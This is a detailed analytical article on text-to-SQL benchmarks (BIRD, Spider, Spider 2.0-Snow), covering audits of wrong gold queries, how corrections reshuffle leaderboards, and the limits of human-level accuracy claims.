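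Public, constructed data is also easier to share. The main benchmark in *Beyond the Harness* is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the tests, and it scores queries mostly on their structure rather than their results. *Beyond the Harness* therefore also uses BEAVER as a public test based on execution. BEAVER's builders could release it only after anonymising the values in the tables and queries, which makes even this data a little less realistic.

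Queries about familiar subjects are also easier to check. A computer science student can tell whether a query about stadiums and concerts is right, but for BEAVER's questions, Chen and colleagues needed six professional administrators who knew the databases. They kept a question only if a majority of at least four reviewers approved it. Vague questions, which are common in real use, are even harder to check because a query can be right for one reading and wrong for another.

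Yu and colleagues knew that real users ask ambiguous questions, but they left such questions out of Spider for two reasons. Spider was meant to test complex queries on new databases, and the best parser's score of 12.4% showed that the task was already hard enough. The first reason still holds for anyone who wants to study that skill alone. The second became weaker as scores on Spider passed 85%, because the difficulties left out of the benchmark were by then a larger part of what kept models from giving useful answers.

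## How often are the benchmarks' own answers wrong?

When a gold query is wrong, execution accuracy marks a correct answer as wrong and accepts one that repeats the annotator's mistake. Researchers who have checked BIRD's development set found annotation errors in anywhere from about 7% to just over 50% of items. An annotation error can be a wrong gold query, wrong evidence or an ambiguous question, and much of the range comes from how strictly the checkers applied that definition.

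### Four kinds of error

Jin and colleagues, who corrected the 100 BIRD items mentioned earlier, also audited BIRD Mini-Dev and the part of Spider 2.0-Snow whose gold queries are public. They distinguish four kinds of error:

| The gold query does not match | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | The question excludes both ends of a range, but the query uses `BETWEEN`, which includes them | 77 | 37 |
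| The data or schema | The question is about schools, but the query omits the condition that separates schools from districts | 152 | 44 |
| Domain knowledge | Racing drivers marked "+1 Lap" finished a lap behind the leader, but the query leaves them out of the finishers | 28 | 9 |
| Every reasonable reading of the question | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
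| **Items with at least one error** | | **263 of 498** | **76 of 121** |

Some items have several errors, so the rows add up to more than the totals.

One of the domain-knowledge errors is in a BIRD question about which state special schools have the most students in grades 1 through 12. The evidence for the question is "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12", and the gold query sorts the schools by the column `Enrollment (K-12)`. But K-12 also includes kindergarten, the year before grade 1. Suppose one school has 60 children in kindergarten and 200 in the later grades, while another has 10 and 230. The gold query ranks the first school higher, with 260 students against 240, although the second has more students in grades 1 through 12.

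A question in Spider 2.0-Snow asks for a summary of the weather in July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The gold query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but Snowflake's function takes the longitude first, so the query searches for weather in north-western Ukraine. The numbers are valid coordinates in either order, so the database reports no error. Jin and colleagues count this as a mismatch between query and question.

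The query about the weather is indefensible. The K-12 query is more debatable because, although it is wrong about schools, it matches the evidence, and a system given the same evidence could fairly be expected to follow it.

### An AI reviewer, then human experts

Jin and colleagues first checked items with a program built on OpenAI's o3 model. The program runs a small query to test one aspect of the gold query, uses the result to choose the next test, and writes a report after at most 30 rounds. Checking an item cost $0.44 on average for BIRD and $1.11 for Spider 2.0-Snow. Two of the four researchers then independently judged each flagged item, and all four discussed any disagreement. Finally, they searched other questions on the same databases for the same mistakes and, for BIRD, added the errors that another team, Arcwise, had reported in 2024.

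BIRD Mini-Dev has 498 distinct items. The program flagged 274 of them, the experts upheld 228 of those flags, and the last stage brought the total to 263, or 52.8% of the items. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 gold queries, but only 121 were public. The program flagged 79 of those 121, the experts upheld 70 of the flags, and the final count was 76, or 62.8% of the public queries.

This design could make the rates too high or too low. Before judging an item, the experts read a report of arguments that it was wrong, which may have swayed them in doubtful cases and raised the rates. They also did not examine every item the program had passed, so they may have missed some errors. In a later audit of BIRD's training data, Zhu and Choi had experts study each item before seeing the report of a similar program, also built on o3. That program had caught only 24.5% of the errors.

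The 62.8% rate for Spider 2.0-Snow describes the benchmark as of 20 August 2025. An earlier version of the audit, Jin, Choi and colleagues' *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, gave 66.1%, but it used the questions as they were before the Spider 2.0 team revised them in July 2025 to remove ambiguities. The team updated the gold queries on 29 October 2025, so the 62.8% rate can't be applied to scores calculated with the current answers. The 426 unpublished answers may also be more or less accurate than the 121 public ones.

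Even a correct gold query can produce a wrong score if the data changes. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* distinguishes this data drift from annotation errors. Some of Spider 2.0's databases are live, so the same system can score differently on different dates.

### Why the audits disagree

Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, looked at 102 questions from Spider's development set that two leading systems had both failed. They judged the systems' queries and the gold queries without knowing which was which, and found only 67.3% of the gold queries correct. They judged 81.6% of the queries from DIN-SQL, a system they had built on GPT-4, to be correct, although the benchmark had marked all 102 wrong. Both queries can be right if the question has two readings. For example, when a question asked for the name of a car maker, one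 query returned "Ford" and the other "Ford Motor Company".

A third of the gold queries in this sample were wrong, but the rate for Spider as a whole must be lower, because wrong gold queries are especially common among questions that good systems fail. The wrong queries in the sample make up only about 3% of the development set. This is a minimum, because there may be others among the questions that at least one system passed.

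Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, checked all 106 development questions on BIRD's financial database and 20 on each of four others. They found faults in 49% of the financial items and in 15% to 45% of the items on each of the other databases. Of all 186 items, 42% had faults, but only 21% had a wrong gold query. Many of the other faults were spelling or grammar mistakes, which a system can usually handle. One of the wrong queries linked clients to accounts by district, so it matched each client with the accounts of everyone in the same district.

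Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, had two doctoral students check 200 random items from BIRD's development set, with two professors settling disagreements. They found 68 errors, or 34%. They also built an automatic detector that compares the gold query with queries from four language models. To estimate the true error rate e from the share of items flagged, they allowed for the detector's mistakes:

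$$\text{share flagged} = 0.86\,e + 0.09\,(1 - e)$$

On the version of BIRD released in November 2025, the detector caught 86% of the known errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct items. It flagged 37.2% of the whole set. Together, these rates imply an estimated error rate of about 37% (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). The same method gave an estimate of 27% for Spider's development set (21% to 33%).

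Zhou and colleagues also cite two earlier projects with very different results, NL2SQL-BUGs and SQLDriller. Two other papers from 2026 give figures in between. *MCI-SQL* (2026) introduces a version of BIRD's development set with 412 corrected items. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded the reference answers and could label a question ambiguous instead of calling its answer wrong. The table lists the rates for BIRD:

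| Audit | Items checked | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| NL2SQL-BUGs | Development set | 6.9% |
| *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* | Development set | 10.5%, ambiguous questions apart |
| *MCI-SQL* | Development set | 27% |
| Arcwise | Mini-Dev | 32.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 random development items | 34% |
| Wretblad and colleagues | 186 development items on five databases | 42% |
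| SQLDriller | Development set | 50.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | Mini-Dev | 52.8% |

Part of the spread comes from how hard people looked. Jin and colleagues started with Arcwise's 161 errors on the same items and found 102 more. But strictness matters at least as much, as the two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev that they released make clear. In one version, they took each question and its evidence as written, faults included, and changed only the gold queries. In the other, they repaired the questions and evidence too. Zhu and Choi counted the changes:

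| Part of the item | Only gold queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gold query | 80 (16.1%) | 132 (26.5%) |
| Question | 0 | 88 (17.7%) |
| Evidence | 0 | 97 (19.4%) |

The same researchers changed 16% of the gold queries when they accepted the questions' wording, but found something wrong with 53% of the same items. The 16% figure is the better guide to how often a system's correct answer is marked wrong, while the 53% figure is relevant to whether the questions have a single right answer.

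Many disputed cases follow a few patterns. Jin and colleagues count it as an error when BIRD's queries calculate patients' ages from the years alone, because age should be measured in completed years. Zhou and colleagues count a gold query as wrong if it ends in `LIMIT 1` and several rows tie for first place. About 16% of the gold queries in the development sets of both Spider and BIRD use `LIMIT 1`, so ties are a common risk. When Pourreza and Rafiei rewrote such queries to return every tied row, and fixed some faulty grouping, the rewritten queries scored 92.3% on Spider and 96.9% on BIRD against the originals.

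The two students who labelled items for Zhou and colleagues disagreed on about one item in seven, even though they were trained and followed the same instructions.

### How many failures are really the benchmark's?

For a developer reading through a system's failures, the share caused by bad labels matters more than the overall error rate. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) estimated this share at Google in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*. They built two ways for a language model to check a query without seeing the gold query. In one, the model translates the query back into ordinary language and compares the result with the question. In the other, it creates a small database, derives the expected answer from the question, and checks whether the query returns it.

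They used these methods to examine Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, and traced more than two-thirds of their generator's apparent failures to flawed labels. The share of all labels that are flawed could be much lower. For example, if a system fails 150 of 1,000 questions and 100 of those failures come from bad labels, only 10% of all labels have been shown to be bad, which is consistent with even the audits that reported lower error rates. Checking only failures also misses bad labels where the system made the same mistake as the annotator.

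The share of failures caused by wrong benchmark answers should rise as systems improve, because the systems make fewer mistakes while the wrong answers stay the same.

### BIRD's training set

Errors in training data do a different kind of harm, because a model can learn them. Zhu and Choi had experts review about 2,500 random items from BIRD's training set and correct any errors. They found at least one error in 61.1% of the items, and corrected 52.1% of the gold queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the evidence. A second expert checked every correction and rejected 16.2% of the first attempts, and some items needed four rounds.

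Some of the mistakes leave no room for argument:

- A question asks about users whose tweets had over 1,000 likes, but the gold query looks for more than 10.
- A question asks for the five products that customers ordered in the largest quantities, but the gold query sorts by `UnitsInStock`, a column that does not exist in that table.
- A question asks about products that the company has discontinued, but the database does not record this. Zhu and Choi dropped such items, which made up 1.5% of the sample.

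Others concern repeated rows and ties, as in the development set. Zhu and Choi counted a correction only if the new query returned a different result from the old one, so the 52.1% excludes harmless differences in style. But they could rewrite vague questions, and their standard is closer to the stricter of the two versions of Mini-Dev. Their audit comes from the same research group as Jin and colleagues' audit, so its similar rate does not independently confirm the earlier finding.

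The errors also affected training. A model trained on the uncorrected items used `DISTINCT` properly in only 5 of 30 problems that required it. Training on the corrected items instead raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points on the two corrected versions of Mini-Dev.

### Sixteen systems scored again

To see how much the errors distort BIRD's leaderboard, Jin and colleagues ran all 16 open-source systems that they could reproduce on both the original and the corrected versions of their 100 randomly chosen items. Accuracy rose for 12 systems and fell for four, with relative changes from −7% to +31%, or from −4 to +19 points, as Jin and colleagues put it in a later summary. The systems moved five places on average, and some moved nine:

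| System | Relative change in accuracy | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | +30.6% | 7th | 1st (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | +29.3% | 14th | 5th |
| GenaSQL | +26.6% | 6th | 1st (tied) |
| GSR | +3% | 4th | 13th |
| OpenSearch-SQL | −2.8% | 2nd | 11th |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. On 12 of the items it gained, Jin and colleagues had changed only the gold query, and in 11 of those, CHESS's original query already matched the correction. In five, the annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of a `COUNT` and so counted repeated rows. OpenSearch-SQL had also left it out in four of those five, so it lost points once the gold queries were corrected. In an earlier, smaller test, Wretblad and colleagues corrected the gold queries for BIRD's financial database and found that GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt overtook two elaborate methods built on the same model.

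Only part of CHESS's gain makes up for unfair marking. Another 14 of the items it gained had a rewritten question or evidence as well as a new gold query, which made the task clearer.

With only 100 items, some of these conclusions are better supported than others. The corrections turned 26 of CHESS's answers from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong, which is very unlikely to be chance. A version of CodeS trained on BIRD fell from 56% to 52%, but it gained 9 items and lost 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual rankings are even less certain, because each item is worth a full percentage point and a score of around 70% on 100 items has a margin of error of about 9 points.

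Jin and colleagues also compared whole rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The systems' order on the 100 original items correlated at 0.85 with their order on the full development set, so the sample was reasonably representative. The correlation between the original and corrected versions of the 100 items was only 0.32. With only 16 systems, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. This is good evidence that the corrections changed the order, but the range is too wide to show that the old order was meaningless.

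The ranking also depends on which parts of the benchmark are corrected. When people corrected only the gold queries in the same 100 items, the ranking correlated at just 0.59 with the ranking after full correction. The two versions may favor different skills, such as coping with vague questions or writing good SQL from clear instructions.

### How large a lead has to be

Zhou and colleagues calculated how far two systems' scores on the full development set must differ before the errors can no longer explain the gap. Correcting one item can change the gap by at most two items' worth, if one system gains the point and the other loses it. If e items are flawed out of N, and each correction is equally likely to favour either system, the standard deviation of the total change is at most

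$$\frac{2\sqrt{e}}{N} = \frac{2\sqrt{564}}{1{,}534} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

Here 564 is 37% of the 1,534 items. For 95% confidence, the gap must be at least 1.645 times as large, or 5.09 points. None of the 20 systems below the leader was that far behind.

Zhou and colleagues call this estimate conservative because few corrections would help one system and hurt the other. But it also assumes that the errors don't consistently favour one system, and CHESS and OpenSearch-SQL show that they can. If only one system has learned the annotators' habits, the errors no longer cancel out and could produce even a lead of more than 5 points.

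BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set that outsiders can't check. Zhou and colleagues found that the top 30 systems rank in much the same order on it as on the development set, and that the two orders match more closely than their noise calculation predicts. They suggest that both sets may contain similar errors. Another possible explanation is that small leads on the development set are more reliable than Zhou and colleagues assumed. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

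### The maintainers' corrections

The BIRD team has invited reports of wrong gold queries since June 2023. In July, it began accepting answers with or without tied rows for queries that end in `LIMIT 1`. In September, it released a cleaned development set, which raised ChatGPT's score from 37.22% to 42.24% and GPT-4's from 46.35% to 49.15%, according to the benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. Scores from before and after that release are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

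A second revision followed on 6 November 2025. According to BIRD (2025), five doctoral researchers led a review of every item, with help from experienced engineers and master's students. Zhou and colleagues compared this release with an earlier copy and found changes to 475 gold queries. In 109 cases, the question and evidence were unchanged but the new query returned a different result, and all 109 old queries proved wrong.

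Yet the BIRD team had changed only 21 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found in their random sample. Their estimate of the error rate fell from 39% to 37%, a drop well within the margin of error. The BIRD team may have reviewed some of the other 47 and considered them acceptable, as it does with ties.

Repeated review didn't remove all the errors from Spider 2.0 either. While building it, Lei and colleagues corrected 45% of the examples in a first round of checks and only 5% in a second, but Jin and colleagues later found faults in 62.8% of the items they could check.

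### Do harder benchmarks contain more errors?

Rates from different audits can't answer this, because the auditors used different standards. Three teams, however, each examined two benchmarks:

| Team | Simpler benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Spider, 27% | BIRD, 37% |
| SQLDriller | Spider, 37.7% | BIRD, 50.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | BIRD Mini-Dev, 52.8% | Spider 2.0-Snow, 62.8% |

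In each case the harder benchmark has an error rate 10 to 12 points higher. Difficulty may cause the additional errors, but the benchmarks also had different annotators, budgets and checking procedures.

The types of error suggest that understanding the data and schema is a bigger difficulty than domain knowledge. Misunderstandings of the data or schema affected 31% of items in BIRD Mini-Dev and 36% in Spider 2.0-Snow, more than any other type, while mistakes about domain knowledge affected only 6% and 7%. But providing external knowledge adds another source of error. About a fifth of Mini-Dev's evidence needed correcting. Spider doesn't have this problem because it provides no evidence.

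Questions that BIRD rates as simple seem only slightly less prone to error than harder ones. They accounted for 54% of the set of known errors that Zhou and colleagues assembled, and 62% of the random sample of questions that Jin and colleagues drew. But some questions may be rated simple because of an annotation error, since annotators sometimes wrote a simpler query than the question required. When Zhu and Choi corrected BIRD's training items, the average number of sub-queries per gold query rose from 0.09 to 0.26.

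Wretblad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared databases. BIRD's questions about superheroes and about Californian schools are both mostly simple, but 3 of 20 superhero items had a fault and 9 of 20 schools items did. Superhero data such as hair colour is easy to interpret, whereas the schools database mixes schools with districts and kindergarten with later grades. Twenty items per database are too few to establish that untidy data leads to more faults. A proper test would have the same annotators write equally difficult questions for a tidy database and an untidy one.

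## What do the differences between models' scores on these benchmarks show?

The best scores have risen on every benchmark that still attracts new results, but at very different speeds. BIRD's scores up to July 2024 come from the leaderboard on its website, its 2025 score from *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025), and its August 2026 score from *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). For the Snow version of Spider 2.0, the first score comes from Hao AI Lab, the second from BestHub's *How DB‑Surfer’s Agentic NL2SQL Beats the Spider 2.0 Benchmark*, and the third from the leaderboard that Lei and colleagues maintain.

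| Benchmark | Date | Best score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 2017 | 59.4% | Execution |
| Spider | 2018 | 12.4% | Exact match |
| | 2020 | 70.5% | Exact match |
| | 2023 | 85.3% | Execution |
| | 2024 | 91.2% | Execution |
| KaggleDBQA | 2021 | 26.8% | Exact match |
| | 2025 | 81% | Judged by hand |
| BIRD (hidden test set) | March 2023 | 40.1% | Execution |
| | July 2023 | 54.9% | Execution |
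| | January 2024 | 65.5% | Execution |
| | July 2024 | 71.8% | Execution |
| | September 2025 | 81.7% | Execution |
| | August 2026 | About 82% | Execution |
| Spider 2.0 (full version) | 2024 | 21.3% | Success rate |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Early 2025 | 31.3% | Execution |
| | August 2025 | 59.8% | Execution |
| | May 2026 | 90.3% | Execution |

The 2025 KaggleDBQA figure is the overall accuracy of the GPT-4o system that Khosravi Kazazi and colleagues tested, so it can't be compared with the 2021 exact-match score. Most current comparisons no longer include WikiSQL, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* classes as a starter benchmark. Wizwand still listed 91.2% as the best Spider test score in June 2026, which probably reflects how few teams still compete on Spider more than what models can do.

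The paper on Spider 2.0 reports that an agent running on OpenAI's o1-preview scored 21.3% on that benchmark, compared with 91.2% on Spider and 73.0% on BIRD. (The project's website gives 17.1% for o1-preview, apparently from an earlier version of the experiment.) The two higher scores were most likely records set by other systems built for those benchmarks, since 91.2% is also the best score on Wizwand's list for Spider and 73.0% is close to the top of BIRD's leaderboard at the time.

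Scores on BIRD's leaderboard have hardly changed since September 2025, although language models have improved a great deal. Mistakes in the benchmark may be one reason. On the 498 questions of BIRD Mini-Dev, experts who took the questions as written still had to correct 16% of the gold queries. If the hidden test set is similar, a system that always answered correctly would score about 84%. However, people scored 92.96% on that test set in 2023. Either it contains fewer mistakes, or those people, who were data engineers and database students, shared the annotators' habits.

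### One model, many systems

Most entries on these leaderboards are systems that call a language model several times. They may first pick out the relevant tables, then write several queries, repair those that fail and choose among the rest. The leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow shows how much this software matters, because several teams used the same models. In the table, Spider-Agent is a simple agent by Lei and colleagues that lets a model explore the database and run trial queries:

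| Model | With Spider-Agent | With other systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.98% | DIN-SQL 0.00%, CHESS 1.28%, DAIL-SQL 2.20% |
| o1-preview | 23.58% | ReFoRCE 31.26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.78% | ReFoRCE 38.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.55% | AutoLink 54.84%, DSR-SQL 63.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.78% | Chat2DB 38.39%, WindAgent 61.43% |

The choice of software changed DeepSeek-R1's score by 53 points, while the best and worst models in Spider-Agent were only 26 points apart. The software can also change which model appears stronger. Claude Sonnet 4 scored far higher than DeepSeek-R1 in Spider-Agent, but the best system using DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the best one in the table using Claude Sonnet 4. The three lowest-scoring methods with GPT-4o had all done well on Spider or BIRD, and they let the model explore the database much less than the newer systems do.

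Elaborate software around a model doesn't always improve its score. Liu and colleagues tested SQL with AI functions on tasks they had rewritten from Spider 2.0-Snow. Three frameworks designed for ordinary text-to-SQL did no better than Spider-Agent with the same model. Those frameworks concentrate on finding the right tables, which a strong model may now be able to do by exploring the database. The rewritten instructions were also more explicit than the originals, so the model had less to work out.

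BIRD has a separate track for single models. According to Google Cloud, the track's rules restrict complex preprocessing, retrieval and agent frameworks. Google scored 76.13% there in October 2025. In June 2026, *谷歌推出Gemini-SQL2模型*, an article on the Chinese technology news site ITBear, reported 80.04% for Gemini-SQL2, which Google built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This narrowed the gap to the best multi-step system to about 2 points, from more than 5 in autumn 2025.

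The models on this track are still not the ones ordinary customers use. Google trained its entries for text-to-SQL, and its 2025 method also used self-consistency, in which a model writes several queries for a question and the system picks one whose result most of the others share. Google's earlier general models scored much lower on BIRD's development set, with 57.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 54.4% for Gemma 3 27B. The gap between these scores and those from 2025 and 2026 doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the model generation and the test set also changed.

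Two studies used more controlled comparisons, which make it possible to trace a difference in scores to the model or to the method. In *NL2SQLBench*, Hou, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran ten published methods on the same two models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, and measured separately how well each method selected tables, wrote queries and revised them. In *How Far Do On-Prem Open LLMs Get on Text-to-SQL?*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested open-weight models of different sizes with different techniques, all on BIRD's development set.

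Models' scores are comparable only if the scoring program is also the same. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that programs for measuring execution accuracy handle extra columns, row order and empty results differently. Two papers can therefore report different accuracies for identical queries.

### How the mix of questions moves the total

A benchmark's score is an average, so it depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains. If a share s of the questions is simple and the rest need nested queries, the total is

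$$T = s\,a + (1 - s)\,b$$

where a is the model's accuracy on simple questions and b its accuracy on nested ones. Here are two invented models and two invented benchmarks. Benchmark A has 80% simple questions, and benchmark B has 20%:

| | Simple questions | Nested questions | Total on A | Total on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 40% | 84% | 51% |
| Model Y | 85% | 60% | 80% | 65% |

Model X's total on A is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84. On B it is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 40 = 51. Its score falls by 33 points even though its abilities are the same. X scores higher than Y on A but lower than Y on B. The benchmarks differ only in their proportion of nested questions, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that X had trouble with B's databases.

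The effect is smaller with real figures, but still noticeable. If 30% of BIRD's questions had been simple and 60% moderate, instead of roughly the reverse, ChatGPT would have scored about 31% overall instead of 37%, with the same accuracy at each of the three difficulty levels.

Zhu and Choi ran several systems on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev and on the 135 SQLite tasks from Spider 2.0:

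| System | BIRD, gold queries corrected | BIRD, everything corrected | Spider 2.0, SQLite tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (XiYan-32B) | 71.08% | 75.70% | 10.37% |
| SHARE (GPT-5.2) | 71.29% | 75.70% | 21.48% |
| Contextual-SQL (XiYan-32B) | 75.10% | 79.12% | 11.11% |
| GenaSQL (GPT-5.2) | 81.73% | 84.94% | 34.81% |
| OpenSearch-SQL (GPT-5.2) | 82.93% | 88.15% | 34.07% |
| ReViSQL-235B | 87.34% | 88.75% | 37.04% |

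CSC-SQL and SHARE scored almost the same on BIRD, but SHARE solved 29 of the Spider 2.0 tasks and CSC-SQL only 14. Contextual-SQL beat SHARE by 19 questions out of 498 on BIRD, which could be chance, but it did much worse than SHARE on Spider 2.0, which is harder to explain that way. The two systems that did worst on Spider 2.0 both generate their queries with small specialised models, while SHARE, GenaSQL and OpenSearch-SQL use the general model GPT-5.2. The developers of the two weaker systems may have specialised them too closely for questions like BIRD's, or a 32-billion-parameter model may be too weak for long queries, and the table doesn't show which.

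Comparing systems' scores on BIRD and Spider 2.0 gives some idea of how well a good BIRD score predicts results on other benchmarks. Apart from the systems with specialised models, those that scored higher on BIRD mostly scored higher on Spider 2.0 too. But a system that answered more than four fifths of BIRD's questions correctly still failed about two thirds of the Spider 2.0 tasks.

### From Spider to BIRD

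The models that Li and colleagues ran on both Spider and BIRD did much worse on BIRD. For example, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* gives the execution accuracy of DIN-SQL with GPT-4 as 85.3% on Spider's test set and 55.9% on BIRD's. The model and the method are the same, so the drop of 29.4 points must come from the benchmarks.

This is good evidence that BIRD is harder, but not of what makes it harder. Many things change at once between the two benchmarks, and each needs its own experiment:

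| What changes | Spider | BIRD | An experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns per database | 27.1 | 54.2 | Add irrelevant columns to the same questions |
| External knowledge | Rarely needed | Usually needed | Ask the same questions with and without it |
| Column names | Plain words | Some obscure | Rename the columns and change nothing else |
| Length of gold query | 18.5 tokens | 30.9 tokens | Compare short and long queries on the same databases |
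| Faulty items | About 27% | About 37% | Score the same answers against corrected gold queries |

The effects of each cause, measured separately, may not add up to 29.4 points. In an invented example, a model scores 85% on a small database with plain codes. It scores 80% with a larger schema, 75% with obscure codes, and 60% with both. The larger schema alone lowers the score by 5 points and the codes alone by 10, but together they lower it by 25, perhaps because the model has to search many more columns to find out what a code means. The extra 10 points can't be attributed to either cause alone. Researchers have to test all four combinations to find such effects.

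*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* describes SQL2NL, a method for isolating the effect of a question's wording on models' scores. A language model receives a gold query and the schema, and writes new questions that should have the same answer. It is told not to use table or column names. Automatic checks and human reviewers then look for paraphrases that changed the meaning. A LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters lost about 10 points on paraphrased Spider and BIRD questions, and smaller models lost proportionally more. The loss was greatest for queries with several joins or nesting. Letting a model try several times recovered part of the loss, so the models could often still write the right query, but less reliably.

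Only one of the two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev repairs the questions and evidence, so the gap between a system's two scores in the table above is mostly due to flawed wording. The gap was 5.2 points for OpenSearch-SQL but only 1.4 for ReViSQL-235B. Some gold queries also differ between the two versions, so these gaps don't measure the effect of wording exactly.

### ReViSQL-K2.6 and the human mark

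In 2026, Zhu and Choi reported that a model had reached human-level accuracy on BIRD for the first time. They made the model, ReViSQL-K2.6, by training Kimi-K2.6 on their corrected BIRD questions, with the extra reward for using the evidence, and wrote that it exceeds the human mark of 92.96%. They announced the result on the website of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company whose training service they had used.

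| | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | BIRD's original hidden test set | 92.96% |
| ReViSQL-K2.6, one query | Mini-Dev, gold queries corrected | 91.4% |
| ReViSQL-K2.6, 16 queries | Mini-Dev, gold queries corrected | 93.0% |
| ReViSQL-K2.6, one query | Mini-Dev, everything corrected | 93.8% |
| ReViSQL-K2.6, 16 queries | Mini-Dev, everything corrected | 94.2% |

The system groups the 16 queries by result and submits one from the largest group, without access to the gold answer, so it gets only one chance to be right. This is a fair way to use a model, though it raises the cost to $0.56 per question.

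A bigger problem is that people and the model answered different questions. Nobody has measured how well people do on the corrected set. They might do better, because the scorer would no longer reject correct answers that disagree with a faulty gold query. One system, CHESS, gained 19 points when Jin and colleagues corrected 100 items. People might also do worse, if some of their original points came from making the same mistakes as the annotators.

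The model's lead is also tiny. On the version with only the gold queries corrected, it is 0.04 points, less than the 0.2 points that one of the 498 questions is worth. The 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from 90.4% to 94.9%. Zhu and Choi treat the human score as exact, although it also came from a limited set of questions and people. Their paper's more cautious wording, that the model is statistically indistinguishable from the human mark, fits the evidence better than "exceeds".

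The training data may also have given the model an advantage over other systems. Researchers from the same group corrected both the training questions and the final version of the test. In the training questions, they systematically corrected how gold queries handled ties, repeated rows and missing values, so a model trained on them could learn which choices these researchers consider right. Systems trained on BIRD's original data would have learned the original annotators' choices instead.

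Zhu and Choi's own experiments are consistent with this. Going by the differences they report, the untrained Kimi-K2.6 scored about 81% on the version with corrected gold queries. Training on BIRD's original data lowered that to about 74%, even though it had 3.8 times as many examples as the corrected data. Training on the corrected data instead raised the score to about 89%, including 2.8 points from the new rewards. But learned conventions aren't the whole explanation. Qwen3-235B also scored 12 to 14 points higher on Spider 2.0, which has different databases and annotators, when trained on the corrected data rather than the original.

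Zhu and Choi then examined the model's remaining failures on both versions. In 44 of 64 cases (69%), they judged that the question was ambiguous and the model had chosen a reasonable reading. For "Fresno schools", the model searched the city of Fresno, while the gold query searched Fresno County. When asked for a lap time, the model returned it in its usual written form, while the gold query returned it in milliseconds. Of the 20 real mistakes, 12 involved a condition that the schema or the data made necessary, such as one that excludes rows describing districts instead of schools.

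So the model can answer most questions of this kind, and further gains on this test would depend increasingly on guessing what the annotators meant. To find out whether it is better than people, researchers would have to give the model and people the same corrected questions and evidence, and score them by the same rules. Testing the model on BIRD's hidden test set would be a useful second check.

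### How Spider 2.0-Snow reached 90%

The top entry on Spider 2.0-Snow in May 2026 was Native mini, with 90.31%. This is surprising because Jin and colleagues checked the 121 items whose gold queries were public in August 2025 and found faults in 62.8% of them. If that rate applied to the whole benchmark and nothing had changed since, only about 37 of every 100 items would be sound, so a system scoring 90% would have had to match the gold answers on at least 53 of the 63 faulty ones.

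A system can still match the gold answer on some of the faulty tasks. For example, an ambiguous question counts as faulty even if its gold query follows a reasonable reading, and a system may choose the same reading. The maintainers have also changed the answers and the scoring since the audit. Each task originally had one gold query, but Liu and colleagues explain that as more teams took part, the maintainers found many tasks with several valid queries that gave different correct results. The maintainers have kept updating the scoring program to allow for this. They announced a major correction to the program on the website in autumn 2025 and warn there that scores may still change slightly. A score from May 2026 may therefore be based on much better answers than the ones Jin and colleagues checked.

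The third explanation is that teams tuned their systems to the benchmark. Unlike BIRD, Spider 2.0 has no hidden test set. In December 2024, the maintainers released all the questions and correct result tables, but only a few of the gold queries, so that teams could score their own systems. A team can therefore run its system, see which tasks failed, change the instructions and try again.

Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a system whose true accuracy is 85%. On 547 questions, chance moves a score by about 1.5 points in either direction, and the best of the 20 versions would score up to 3 points too high. This kind of luck can't explain a rise from 60% to 90%. But a team that studies its system's failures can raise its score much more, for example by adding rules about how the annotators round numbers or which columns they return. Such rules don't make the system more useful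 to anyone whose preferences differ from the annotators'.

The leaderboard doesn't show how much each explanation contributed. In May 2026, it listed no paper for any of the 12 systems above 64%, so readers could not use it to check how those systems worked. Plain models score much lower. In Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a table from August 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 50.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 49.6% on the Lite version. This version has the same number of tasks as Snow but spreads them over three database systems. Interfaze ranks its own product first, with 52.9%, so its figures call for some caution. Still, these models score about 40 points below the best system on Snow, a gap far larger than differences in SQL dialect are likely to explain.

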